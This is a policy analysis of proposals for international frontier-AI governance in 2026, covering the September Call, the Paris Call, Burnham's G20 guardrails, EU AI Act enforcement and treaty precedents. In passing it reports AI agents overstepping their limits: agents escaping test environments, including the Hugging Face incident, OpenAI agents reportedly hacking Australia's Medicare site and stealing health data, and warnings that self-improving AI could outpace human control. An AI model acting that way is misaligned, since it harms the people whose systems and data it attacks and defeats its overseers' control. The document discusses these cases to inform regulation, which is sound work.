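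Nicole Lemke of the research group interface thought inviting the laboratories showed that Europe was positioning itself to help govern frontier AI. But she warned that expertise accumulates where people build the most advanced systems. She thought Europe did not have to win the AI race but needed enough technical expertise in models and hardware. Verification depends on the same expertise, because an inspector who does not understand a model cannot judge its developer's claims about it.

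Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, criticised the Call. He welcomed the wish to prevent harm, but said that politicians were losing control of companies rather than of a technology. He argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, during which the companies could carry on as before. The EU and the United States could act immediately, he said, by enforcing European law and existing laws against computer attacks and by making developers liable. He expected the irresponsible behaviour to stop soon if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

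He is right about the time, but governments can enforce existing laws while they explore an institution. His argument is therefore a reason to do more than the Call asks, not to refuse to sign it. His remedy also needs an American government willing to prosecute some of the country's most valuable companies. Without one, the EU would face the same problem the sceptics in the Parliament described.

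### From a panel to an institution

In three years von der Leyen moved from proposing an IPCC-like panel to supporting the exploration of an institution that would set standards and enable verification. The change is smaller than it looks, because at Bletchley Park in November 2023 she had already gone beyond the panel. She asked there for independent evaluation, common testing standards and incident reports, all of which appear in the Call in some form. She also proposed a system of alerts, which returned in her 2026 address as "early warning".

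International verification, meetings at capability thresholds, and the idea of one permanent institution to do this work were all new. By 2026 she apparently thought cooperation between European authorities and similar bodies abroad might not be enough.

The EU had made its modest requests in Geneva just before the attack on Hugging Face. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Days later Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for slower development. Von der Leyen cited the incidents and the executives' warnings in her address, so they are the best-supported explanation for her change of position. But the address was about pacing and did not mention an institution, so it is only indirect evidence of why she signed the Call.

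The UN Scientific Panel may also have mattered. Once it existed, there was less reason to keep asking for a body to assess the evidence, and the next question was who should act on its findings. This explanation fits the order of events but does not explain why she acted in September, since the General Assembly had created the Panel more than a year earlier.

A simpler explanation is that the Call was easy to sign. Two other leaders had written it, its main verb was "explore", and it placed no obligations on the Commission. That would explain why she could sign without first settling the matter with the member states, but not why she wanted to. 19 EU governments were not on the launch list, although the text would have placed no obligations on them either.

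Von der Leyen is now pursuing verification in two ways. One is through a small group of like-minded partners, who could start quickly and trust each other with sensitive results, but whose checks would not cover China. The other is through the UN, where China has a vote but agreement would take far longer. Norway is also working with a small group of partners. On 12 November it agreed to cooperate with Britain on AI, including its international governance, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Von der Leyen named Canada and Britain as partners in her address, but only Canada signed the Call.

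## What does Andy Burnham propose, and why did Britain not sign?

Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree a Manchester Compact on AI when its leaders meet in the city in November 2027. He has set out four guardrails for the compact but has not proposed an international AI agency. Other governments launched two texts on frontier AI in autumn 2026, the September 2026 Call and the Paris Call, and Britain was not among the first signatories of either. The most direct explanation comes from an unnamed person, who said Burnham's government was afraid of alienating the White House.

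### The "honest broker"

Burnham addressed the UN General Assembly for the first time on 22 September 2026, the day after Finland and Norway launched the Call. According to the Otago Daily Times, he said that elected governments, not technology companies, had to make the fundamental decisions about AI. He promised to use Britain's G20 presidency to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" that would give governments the access they needed to prepare for new models and would make AI development safe.

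Koopman (2026) reported the plan under the headline *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, but Burnham had promised less than that. A government can endorse a principle without acting on it, and a technical standard is usually voluntary until a law or contract requires it.

Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker", citing its close ties with the United States, its improving relations with the EU and its decent relations with China and India. "We are America's closest ally", he told the Assembly, according to The Journal (2026). A close ally of the United States is not an obvious choice to broker a deal between it and China. The same day, Burnham also announced a partnership with the United States on military AI. The Business Times reported that a British defence taskforce and the US Department of War's digital and AI office would speed up delivery of systems that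 both countries' forces could use together.

Aled Lloyd Owen, who works for a non-profit on responsible AI, told journalists that Burnham's call for common standards gave Xi Jinping a chance to show how much China differed from the Trump administration, according to an article mitk.am published in Armenian. Gina Neff of Cambridge thought Britain might draw the Americans in by acting as an intermediary with China and offering an outside evaluation of their models' safety.

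Burnham was trying to broker an agreement with Donald Trump, who had made this harder a few hours before Burnham spoke. Trump told the Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", and repeated his claim that concerns about AI were a "hoax". Earlier in September he had written on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to a November report by the Associated Press.

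Burnham's office also said officials had told AI leaders that Britain expected "full and total visibility" of new frontier models, though no British law entitled Britain to this. Within days, reports emerged that the White House had asked two companies not to share their newest models with AISI.

### Why Britain did not sign the September 2026 Call

According to the mitk.am article, a person familiar with the government's thinking said Burnham wanted to encourage international cooperation but worried that signing formal agreements at this stage could alienate the White House. A government spokesperson told the same journalists that Britain would keep working closely with the United States and other partners on testing, and repeated the plan for the G20. In the published comments, the spokesperson did not explain why Britain had not signed the Call. Keir Starmer's government did give an explanation,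 though a vague one, for refusing to sign the Paris statement in 2025.

One anonymous source is weak evidence, but the timing supports the claim. The Call appeared on 21 September, when Burnham was about to meet Trump and announce the defence partnership. AISI had just missed its tests of an important American model. It would have been a bad day to sign if Britain wanted to stay on good terms with Washington.

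Other American allies accepted that risk. Mark Carney signed the Call for Canada, and according to the mitk.am article, Australia supports it too. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the UN that OpenAI's agents had hacked the website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and stolen health data. Neff described this as a cybercrime against a state and said that if the United States did not restrain its companies, other countries would have to defend themselves. But Britain probably had more to lose than Canada or Australia, because so much of its influence on AI depends on AISI's early access to American models.

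Burnham may also have wanted to avoid supporting a competitor to his own plan. The signatories of the Call asked UN members to explore an institution, while he was about to propose an agreement through the G20. France may have stayed out for a similar reason. No British government source has given this explanation for Britain's absence, but it is compatible with the fear of offending Trump. A British leader who hoped to persuade Washington in 2027 had a reason not to join an initiative that Washington opposed in 2026.

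Burnham also faced pressure from his own party to be more ambitious. In September, Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to him and to the heads of the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Jones asked for a multinational treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. He said he did not want to ban innovation. A Cabinet Office spokesperson responded to the debate by calling AISI the best-funded institute of its kind, which may be true but has little bearing on whether countries should negotiate a treaty.

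Wendy Hall, a member of the UN's former advisory body, warned the journalists that France, Canada and the EU would push Britain aside if they could. She did not think a British-led initiative could be very powerful at that point, but she wanted Britain to take part in the discussions.

### The Paris Call

Hall's prediction was tested seven weeks later, on 9 November, when Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people, some in Paris and some by video, to discuss the risks of the most advanced models. The meeting followed up talks between political leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June, according to ABC Color's summary of the Élysée's communiqué. The meeting ended with the signing of the Paris Call.

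The signatories' commitments on evaluation are the most detailed. Governments, developers and researchers promised to build a common framework for assessing and managing the risks of frontier models. They would pay particular attention to cyber attacks, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and to the loss of human control. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers now often use their own methods for safety tests, which makes the results hard to compare, so these commitments would be useful even without inspections.

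The signatories promised stronger early warning and better notification of serious failures, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control. Governments would open confidential channels for whistleblowers to report large-scale risks without fear of retaliation. The signatories would also study creating a specific mechanism for international cooperation. ABC Color mentions this mechanism alongside the promises on alerts, so it may turn out to be a system for passing on warnings, which would be much less than the institution in the September 2026 Call.

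The commitments on responsibility apply to both companies and governments. Developers would tell the public about their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate them, and build ways to interrupt a model's operation. Policymakers would clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. The liability commitment could eventually matter more than anything else in the text, because a company that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it. But only national parliaments and courts can make companies liable. The communiqué had no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

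The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part. So did the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, representatives of the UN and the OECD, executives from seven companies and researchers including Yoshua Bengio. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) lists Burnham among the participants.

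Fewer governments signed than attended. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* and Arab 48 list the same six signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United States are not on the list. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that Burnham thanked Macron, talked about treatments for cancer and dementia, stressed the risks of AI and offered AISI's expertise, but it does not mention a signature. Britain therefore very likely did not sign on the day, although the text remained open to other signatories.

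Macron wrote that he had secured commitments "from everyone" on his three priorities (translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*, 2026). Those present may well have agreed on the priorities in general terms. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges between countries on evaluating risk, but said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. A government can hold that view without wanting to sign a common framework.

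Fear of Washington explains Britain's absence in September better than its absence from Paris. Bessent was at the Paris meeting, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the text. These companies depend on the American government's goodwill at least as much as Britain does, and they apparently thought they could sign. Burnham may still have been cautious because it was a public declaration by governments, or he may have preferred to save British commitments for the compact. The government gave no reason in its account of the meeting.

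His absence from the list is also strange because Britain will probably do some of the work. The signatories said they would draw on the International Network, which Britain coordinates. Two of the six governments, Canada's and France's, already belong to it.

The EU's institutions had no official representative at the meeting, according to Al Bayan and Arab 48. Ursula von der Leyen had promised in September to gather the main frontier laboratories herself, but Macron held a similar meeting without the Commission. He told the newspaper Les Echos that France would promote European regulation and press the Americans, Canadians and others to do the same. Three of the six signatory states belong to the EU, but none of them can make commitments on its behalf.

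Hall was about half right. France and Canada have taken a more visible lead, and other governments are now writing the texts that Britain considers. But nobody has shut Britain out. Macron invited Burnham, and Norway signed a statement with Britain three days after the Paris meeting. Canada had renewed its partnership with Britain in October. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026), the two countries agreed to develop compatible standards, share more information about AI security and consider exchanging staff and coordinating their evaluations. Britain seems comfortable with written commitments that are technical and involve one partner at a time.

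### AISI's letter

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee that AI was close to a "tipping point". He based this on a letter from AISI about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems building better versions of themselves without human involvement. Companies already use AI to help build their next models, and AISI wrote that full self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" because they are doing so more and more.

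Burnham read out the institute's warning along with its uncertainty. The institute wrote that it believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could on the present course advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It added that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. These passages appear in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

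AISI's claim about present safety techniques is easier to check than its forecast, because the institute tests safeguards and regularly gets past them, while the forecast depends on extrapolation. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports the cyber trend behind the forecast. The doubling time for cyber tasks fell from about eight months in AISI's 2025 report to under five months by February 2026, and the strongest models released since then have improved even faster. This is good evidence of rapid progress in hacking, but weaker evidence that AI will soon be able to replace the people who design AI, since that also requires choosing research questions and judging results, which are harder to test.

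A cyber attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline the week before. Burnham said that its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, although the investigation was continuing. According to enikos.gr, a Greek site that summarised Politico's reporting on 4 December, a source said that the attack had convinced him that the problem was serious. He then asked AISI for a letter setting out its strongest concerns in time for the hearing. The letter is therefore not a balanced survey, though the concerns may still be valid.

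Politico's sources disagreed about how deeply Burnham had thought about AI. One official had the impression that he did not care about it when he became prime minister in July, and Burnham admitted he had needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister. But a senior official said that he made large interventions only on issues he cared about and had considered deeply. Liz Kendall, who was technology secretary until Burnham abolished the department, said that before he took office the government had discussed putting AI at the centre of the G20 presidency. If so, the plan originated at least partly under Starmer, though his ministers never presented it to Parliament.

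### Four guardrails

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the guardrails that Burnham wants other governments to accept:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
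- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Someone involved in preparing for the hearing told Politico that Burnham and his team were still working on the four guardrails the weekend before, and they do seem slightly unfinished. The guardrail on human control describes an outcome that, according to AISI's own letter, nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The guardrail on public benefit is more an aim than a rule. The other two describe steps a developer could take immediately.

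| Function | Paris Call | Burnham's guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | A public repository of test results | Developers tell governments and the public about risks |
| Set standards | A common framework for assessing and managing risk | New international standards, which AISI is to propose |
| Test or inspect | Developers help independent experts to evaluate models | Independent experts check how developers manage risks |
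| Share incident reports | Early warning and notification of serious incidents | Developers report incidents quickly |
| Convene states at a capability threshold | Nothing | Nothing |
| Enforce | A promise to clarify liability | Nothing |

The guardrails are close to the Paris Call in substance, which makes it harder to argue that Britain objected to what the Paris signatories promised. Burnham has left out the most distinctive idea in the September 2026 Call, that states should meet when a model crosses a capability threshold. This is surprising, since AISI had just warned him about a development that could serve as one. If self-improving AI is as dangerous as he told MPs, governments would presumably want to agree in advance what to do when a laboratory gets close to building it.

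He also has not said who the independent experts would be. AISI is the obvious candidate. Downing Street offered AISI's help to companies that want an independent evaluation, and Burnham said he was opening up its "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. Many governments cannot assess a frontier model, so they would gain from British help. But AISI may not be free to pass on what it learns from companies that cooperate voluntarily. Even Canada and Britain planned to share their most sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. G20 members such as China, India and Brazil do not belong to the alliance.

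Other governments might also doubt that a unit of Britain's Cabinet Office is independent. Each country could use its own institute, but then the American institute would check the American companies, and foreign governments would have to trust its findings. Private auditors could do the checking if governments licensed them and somebody stopped the companies paying them from choosing lenient ones. The International Network could compare the institutes' methods but could not investigate a company.

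The guardrail, as worded, is also limited because experts would check that developers manage risks, but nobody would check that governments make them do so. ICAO audits governments instead. Unless the compact changes, a country could sign it, let its companies ignore the experts, and face no review.

Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain did not need the laboratories' permission and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. That would give the experts a legal right to information without an international agreement. It could also lead a company to leave the British market rather than comply, a risk that is lower for the EU because its market is larger.

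### Burnham's comparison with 2008

Burnham defended the G20 route in his UN speech by citing the 2008 financial crisis. ABC Color reports him saying that the G20 formed small working groups after the crash, and that these succeeded in setting principles which each country then put into practice. Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, hosted its leaders in London in April 2009.

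The method is attractive for AI because a few officials who understand the subject can draft principles more quickly than 193 UN members. Leaders give the draft political weight, and each government applies it through its own laws, so no government has to ratify a treaty or admit foreign inspectors. Burnham would also avoid the EU's lack of a vote at the UN and China's absence from Macron's meeting, because the United States, China and the EU are all G20 members in their own right.

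The leaders of 2009 agreed principles and also created the Financial Stability Board, which conducts peer reviews. Bank regulators later agreed new international rules on capital, the cushion that absorbs a bank's losses, and assessed whether each country had applied them properly. In 2014 they judged the EU "materially non-compliant". The EU suffered no penalty, but the verdict was public. Burnham's UN speech and his November statement propose that countries apply principles, but do not propose that others check whether they have done so.

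Governments were also in a different position in 2008, when banks were failing on both sides of the Atlantic and each country needed the others to act. Today the American government thinks it is winning a race and sees international rules as a handicap. The incidents of 2026 have frightened many governments, but they have not harmed the United States as much as a banking collapse would. An agreement like the one in 2009 might need a disaster first, which Burnham hopes to avoid.

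Bank supervisors also already had legal powers over the banks in their own countries. Britain has no equivalent for frontier AI and is seeking an international agreement before passing its own law. This order is awkward if the agreement leaves each country to apply the principles itself, because other governments could reasonably ask which British law would put them into effect. Even if Britain passed one, the compact would depend mainly on what Congress and the White House chose to do.

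### A "coalition of the willing"

People close to the discussions have described a plan that starts smaller. One senior figure told Politico that Britain needed an approach almost like a coalition of the willing, the name Britain and its partners use for the group of countries supporting Ukraine. Another thought success would be a huge victory for middle powers. Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026) had recommended such coalitions in August, including for the G20 presidency. It argued that countries other than the United States and China face similar dilemmas in dealing with both.

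The G20 operates by consensus, so one member can block a text or weaken it until it is ineffective. A coalition can go ahead with whoever agrees, but it would not include the whole G20, and Burnham promised to bring the leading economies together. He could combine the two approaches by agreeing detailed standards with willing countries and asking the full G20 only to welcome them. That might avoid an American veto, but the result would be quite like the Paris Call, which Britain could already have joined.

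The comparison with Ukraine is not encouraging either. Its coalition has spent almost two years planning postwar security arrangements that do not exist yet.

According to enikos.gr's summary, some people in government imagine two stages. Countries would first agree technical standards, many already under discussion, that AI companies could mostly police themselves. The second stage would be a formal global agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. If this is the plan, independent verification is uncertain at both stages, which would be hard to reconcile with the guardrail under which outside experts check developers.

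Downing Street promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, where Trump is due to hand the presidency to Burnham. These details will be "for discussion", so governments will not have to accept or reject them there. AISI's October list of urgent practices for frontier developers would be a natural starting point. Andrew Strait, who led the institute's work on societal resilience until August, said fully formed standards would take years to develop.

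British officials did not expect much from the Miami summit. They planned to promote the four guardrails in private conversations and hoped Burnham would get a chance to speak publicly about AI. The summit had no separate technology session planned, and after Trump invited Russia, they thought the war in Ukraine would dominate it. Jonathan Black, a former British "sherpa" (the official who negotiates for a leader before a summit), expected something very general, such as a speech. He said the sherpas' meetings in December or January and in March usually settle the outline of what leaders will try to agree.

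Burnham hopes to agree the compact in November 2027, although he told MPs that waiting until then for safeguards would be too late. He could get some safeguards in place sooner by announcing standards with willing countries in the spring or by joining the Paris Call. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat who had questioned Starmer's ministers about binding obligations, said the four principles still needed a great deal of work. A Labour MP told Politico that the approach was a mess and that neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

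## Could Britain and the EU found an agency without the United States and China?

Nearly all developers of frontier AI are American or Chinese, and neither government signed the September 2026 Call. The French company Mistral is the main European exception. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. International law would still let Britain, the EU and other willing countries found an agency. It could assess evidence, write standards and test many models already on sale. But it could not inspect the American and Chinese laboratories that hold the newest models unless the company or its government agreed.

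### The EU's power over its market

The EU's strongest lever is access to its market of about 450 million people. Since 2 August 2026 the European AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models against any company that sells there, wherever it is based.

Every provider must document its model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyber attacks. These duties also apply to developers of open-weight models, as Arab 48 points out, which matters because many leading Chinese models are open-weight. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. EU law therefore already has a threshold that triggers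 duties, though it measures computing power rather than what a model can do.

The AI Office would normally begin by requesting information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains, and the Act lets it demand the technical access it needs. The Commission can then order the company to reduce the risk. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports the same ceiling for the Act's new labelling rules.

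In early November the Commission was still requesting information from AI companies. It sent its first requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. Some requests went to developers of advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training material.

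ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that month that requests for information always come first and that investigations were possible later. "Investigating" was therefore probably too strong a word for what several outlets, among them Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, had said the Office was doing in October. The story came from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

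Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. An international agency that relied on companies' reports would have the same problem, even if reporting were compulsory.

The Act's reach is also in dispute. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules would not be applied during testing, but would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. This broad reading could set off the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Even if the Commission won, this reading would mostly help it after a model had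 escaped. A developer may also be able to avoid the Act by not offering a model in Europe. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the EU had no sales to restrict.

Using the powers could also harm the EU. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission fined Google despite years of American complaints about its digital rules, so threats do not always work. But removing a leading AI model from the market, unlike a fine, would also hurt the European businesses that use it.

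### ASML and the supply of chips

The Dutch government, whose prime minister signed the Call, has influence over the supply of AI hardware. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the processors on which American developers train their models. ASML needs a Dutch licence to export the machines. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has blocked their sale to China since 2019, and it later restricted sales of some older ASML machines too.

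The Netherlands could in theory let ASML sell its lithography machines only to chipmakers whose customers accept inspection, but this threat would be hard to carry out. Machines already in factories would keep working, so refusing to sell new ones would slow the growth of computing power over years without stopping any training run. Withholding spare parts and engineers could have a faster effect, but European industry needs chips from the same factories. The United States could also retaliate, because ASML depends on American components and develops the machines' light source in San Diego.

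The Dutch already ban exports of the best machines to China, so they have less left to threaten it with. They could instead offer to relax the ban in return for inspections. Washington would almost certainly object, and so would Europeans who support the ban for security reasons.

ASML may be more useful to an agency as a source of information. Its sales records show where the most advanced chip factories are and roughly how much they can produce. Inspectors counting AI chips could use those figures to check whether a large number had gone missing.

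### What Britain could add

Britain's market is much smaller than the EU's, and it has no supplier like ASML, but it has people who know how to test frontier models. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment, and has added 38 people to the AI Office, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press story published by KIRO 7. The Commission would save time if AISI shared its methods.

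The EU could trade its legal access to AI models for Britain's expertise. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. It also lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, although AISI might not qualify because it is not a regulator. The idea fits Ursula von der Leyen's September offer to work with Britain, which Reuters reported in *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026).

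However, the exchange could reduce Britain's access to unreleased American models. Developers and the US government might become less willing to allow this access if AISI's staff were also gathering evidence for European fines.

Britain's alliances would help somewhat. Britain regained early access to American models in October after lobbying Washington, and it could share sensitive findings with Canada and Australia, which signed the Call, through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. But the United States also belongs to Five Eyes, and Britain would be reluctant to risk the whole relationship for an AI agency.

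Parliament could pass a law requiring Google DeepMind to open its London laboratory to AISI. This would give Britain a right to inspect at least one leading developer, unless Google moved the work abroad.

### The treaty that both have signed

Britain and the EU could build on the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, which both have signed. Its parties must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also adopt measures on transparency, oversight and responsibility for harm, but each country decides the details (Council of Europe, 2024).

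Public authorities, and companies acting for them, must follow the convention's principles. For other companies, each party can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". The EU declared that it would apply the principles through the AI Act. Norway also chose to apply them, while Ukraine chose other measures. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists no declaration by Britain.

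The exemptions cover much of what a frontier AI agency would be for. The convention leaves out national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might cover the attack on Hugging Face under that exception, but it would not cover most laboratory work. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law calling the obligations "overbroad and fraught with caveats". In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) also expected the exemptions for companies and national security to limit the convention's effect.

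The governments that have ratified the convention would oversee it through a regular meeting called the Conference of the Parties. They would report to the conference on what they had done, which is the least intrusive form of verification. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an account of work by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, explains that the conference would not be a court and could not impose sanctions. It could still interpret the convention and gradually build shared expectations, and Portfolio suggests that this prospect is one reason governments have been slow to ratify. Signing already gives them a good reputation, and for now it requires little more than not undermining the treaty's purpose.

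The convention is not in force. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, according to LexBlog. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, which signed under Joe Biden. Only the EU had ratified it, which it did on 15 May (Council of Europe 2026). The EU counts as one of the five, but it is not a member of the Council of Europe. None of its 27 member states has signed separately, so the three Council of Europe members needed will probably be countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and Britain.

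British ratification would therefore matter, and it does not require US approval. It would not create an inspectorate, but the treaty's preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, so the parties could later add a protocol on frontier AI. That protocol would have to cover unreleased models, which the main text mostly leaves out.

### Three earlier treaties

On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament voted by 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution that includes a call for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that members want the EU to take a leading role. But the United States and the Soviet Union led the work on nuclear non-proliferation, so the precedent is not encouraging for a European founder.

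The United States and the Soviet Union joined the IAEA in 1957. They were enemies, but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. They could also offer reactors, fuel and training to governments that accepted inspection. The agency's inspectors now work in more than 180 states. They missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991 and could not stop North Korea's, but they have given most governments reason to trust that their neighbours are not building nuclear weapons.

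This reasoning only partly applies to AI. The United States and China may both fear terrorists getting powerful models, and could agree to prevent it. But the IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, whereas a frontier AI agency would have to inspect the countries that lead in AI. A European agency would also have much less to offer in return for inspections than the IAEA does, since the best models belong to the companies it would be inspecting.

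The International Criminal Court began work in 2002 without the United States, China or Russia, and more than 120 countries have joined it. It has convicted warlords and issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin. The warrant limits his travel to member states, although Mongolia failed to arrest him in 2024. The Court can prosecute foreigners for crimes on a member's territory even if their own country has not joined. The EU's AI Act similarly applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe. An AI agency without the United States and China could use the same principle to investigate any model that members' citizens use or that damages members' computer systems.

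The International Criminal Court mostly acts after a crime, while an AI agency would try to act before a disaster. The United States could also disrupt an agency it opposed. Trump's government imposed sanctions on Court officials, including judges, which cut them off from American banks and services. An AI agency would be even easier to disrupt if its staff needed American cloud computing to run their tests.

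The Mine Ban Treaty is the most hopeful example. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate it after talks that included the great powers had stalled. It took effect in 1999 without the United States, China or Russia. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in mines has almost disappeared. The United States never joined, but it largely followed the treaty's rules for many years.

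The landmine treaty succeeded partly because a country that cleared its own minefields made its people safer whatever the United States did. But a Dutch ban on a dangerous AI model would not protect Dutch hospitals from someone using it abroad to attack them. Members' restraint also depended on feeling safe. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the treaty because Russia had never been bound by it. The governments of Estonia, Finland and Latvia, which were among the first signatories of the Call, therefore know from experience how difficult it is to keep a rule that a dangerous neighbour ignores.

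### The case for middle powers

Middle powers are countries with enough wealth or diplomatic weight to influence international rules but not enough to impose them. Recent research offers them two strategies for AI.

One option is to agree rules without waiting for Washington. After the Paris summit, the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Regulate or stagnate* (2025) advised the EU to work with Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea. It argued that a patchwork of rules hurts companies more than too much regulation does. If so, a large group of countries with common rules could attract companies by making it simpler to sell in all of them.

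Konstantinos Komaitis's Atlantic Council article, *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, found evidence for this strategy in Johannesburg, where G20 leaders adopted a declaration in November 2025 that linked AI to economic development, although the United States had stayed away and refused to join it. Komaitis argues that standards become part of markets and institutions and are then hard to remove, so a country that stays out may later have to follow rules it did not write.

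This is plausible for data protection or product labels, which companies can adopt at modest cost. It is less persuasive for frontier AI, where the rule might require a company to delay its best product. The Johannesburg declaration was non-binding and contained no such requirement, and the countries that wrote it were more interested in access to AI than in inspections. None of the five countries the European Council on Foreign Relations named was on the Call's launch list.

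The other strategy is to organise so that the great powers have a reason to negotiate. Chatham House's recommendation that Britain build coalitions of middle powers in the G20 could serve this purpose. The 2025 draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence instead put the United States and China at the head of the coalition, because its demands include stopping the world's largest training runs, which other countries cannot do without them. Those countries can still write common tests on their own.

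### The Call's signatories plus Britain

Suppose Britain founded a body with everyone on the Finnish president's launch list, which names 20 countries and the European Commission. The body would include six of the ten founding members of the International Network, but not France, Japan, South Korea or the United States. It could start as a voluntary board, like the Financial Stability Board, and negotiate a treaty later. The EU itself would have to join, not just the eight member states on the list, because the Commission holds the powers over general-purpose models.

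| Function | Possible at once | Needs companies' consent | Needs Washington or Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Reviews of published research and members' own tests | Unpublished results | Secret government assessments |
| Set standards | Common tests and rules for members' markets | Use by developers elsewhere | Worldwide rules |
| Test or inspect | Tests of open-weight models, and EU evaluations of models on its market | Early access to closed models | Inspections on American or Chinese soil |
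| Share incident reports | Exchange of what members may lawfully share | Reports that no member's law requires | Reports made only to those governments |
| Convene states at a capability threshold | A meeting of members | Early results that show a model has crossed it | A joint decision to slow development |
| Enforce | Limits on sales, as far as members' laws allow | Nothing | Orders to stop training there |

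The body could assess the science immediately, but it should not duplicate the work of the UN Scientific Panel. It would add most by running tests, which the Panel does not do, and giving the Panel the results.

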